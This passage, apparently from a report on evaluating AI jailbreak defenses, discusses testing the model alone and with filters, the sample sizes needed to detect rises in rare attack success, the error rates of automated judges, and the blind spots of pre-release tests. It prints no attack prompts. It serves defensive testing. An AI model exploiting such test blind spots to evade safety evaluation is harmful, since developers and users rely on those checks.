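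A test of defenses against one-shot attacks would send one newly written prompt per request, both to the model alone and to the product with its filters. Testing the model alone can reveal a weakness that the filters currently hide. Reusing some prompts from the previous test makes the results easier to compare, but new ones are necessary because developers may have trained the model on the old ones.

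Detecting changes in how often rare attacks succeed requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 0.5% to 3%, a developer would need roughly 430 requests per category for each version. The Italian Institute's test averaged about 142 requests per subcategory, so even a test of that size could miss such a rise within a single subcategory.

The judge's errors limit precision further. The judge that Luo and Han used agreed with human labels on 82% of responses from undefended models and 90% from defended ones, in a sample that deliberately included many disputed cases. Error rates close to those (18% and 10%) would hide a rise of two or three percentage points, so these tests need a human audit too.

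A test in which every attack fails can't rule out prompts that the testers didn't think of. In pilot runs, Luo and Han found that their attacks almost never worked on the most advanced commercial models, so they left those models out of their study. But that result covers 19 published attacks, and in Franco's study, persuasive prompts written for particular requests still worked on some recent models. A test before release also can't include what attackers will learn by studying the finished product. Its results go out of date when the provider changes a filter, as Anthropic did three weeks after releasing Fable 5, so developers should repeat the test after each such change.
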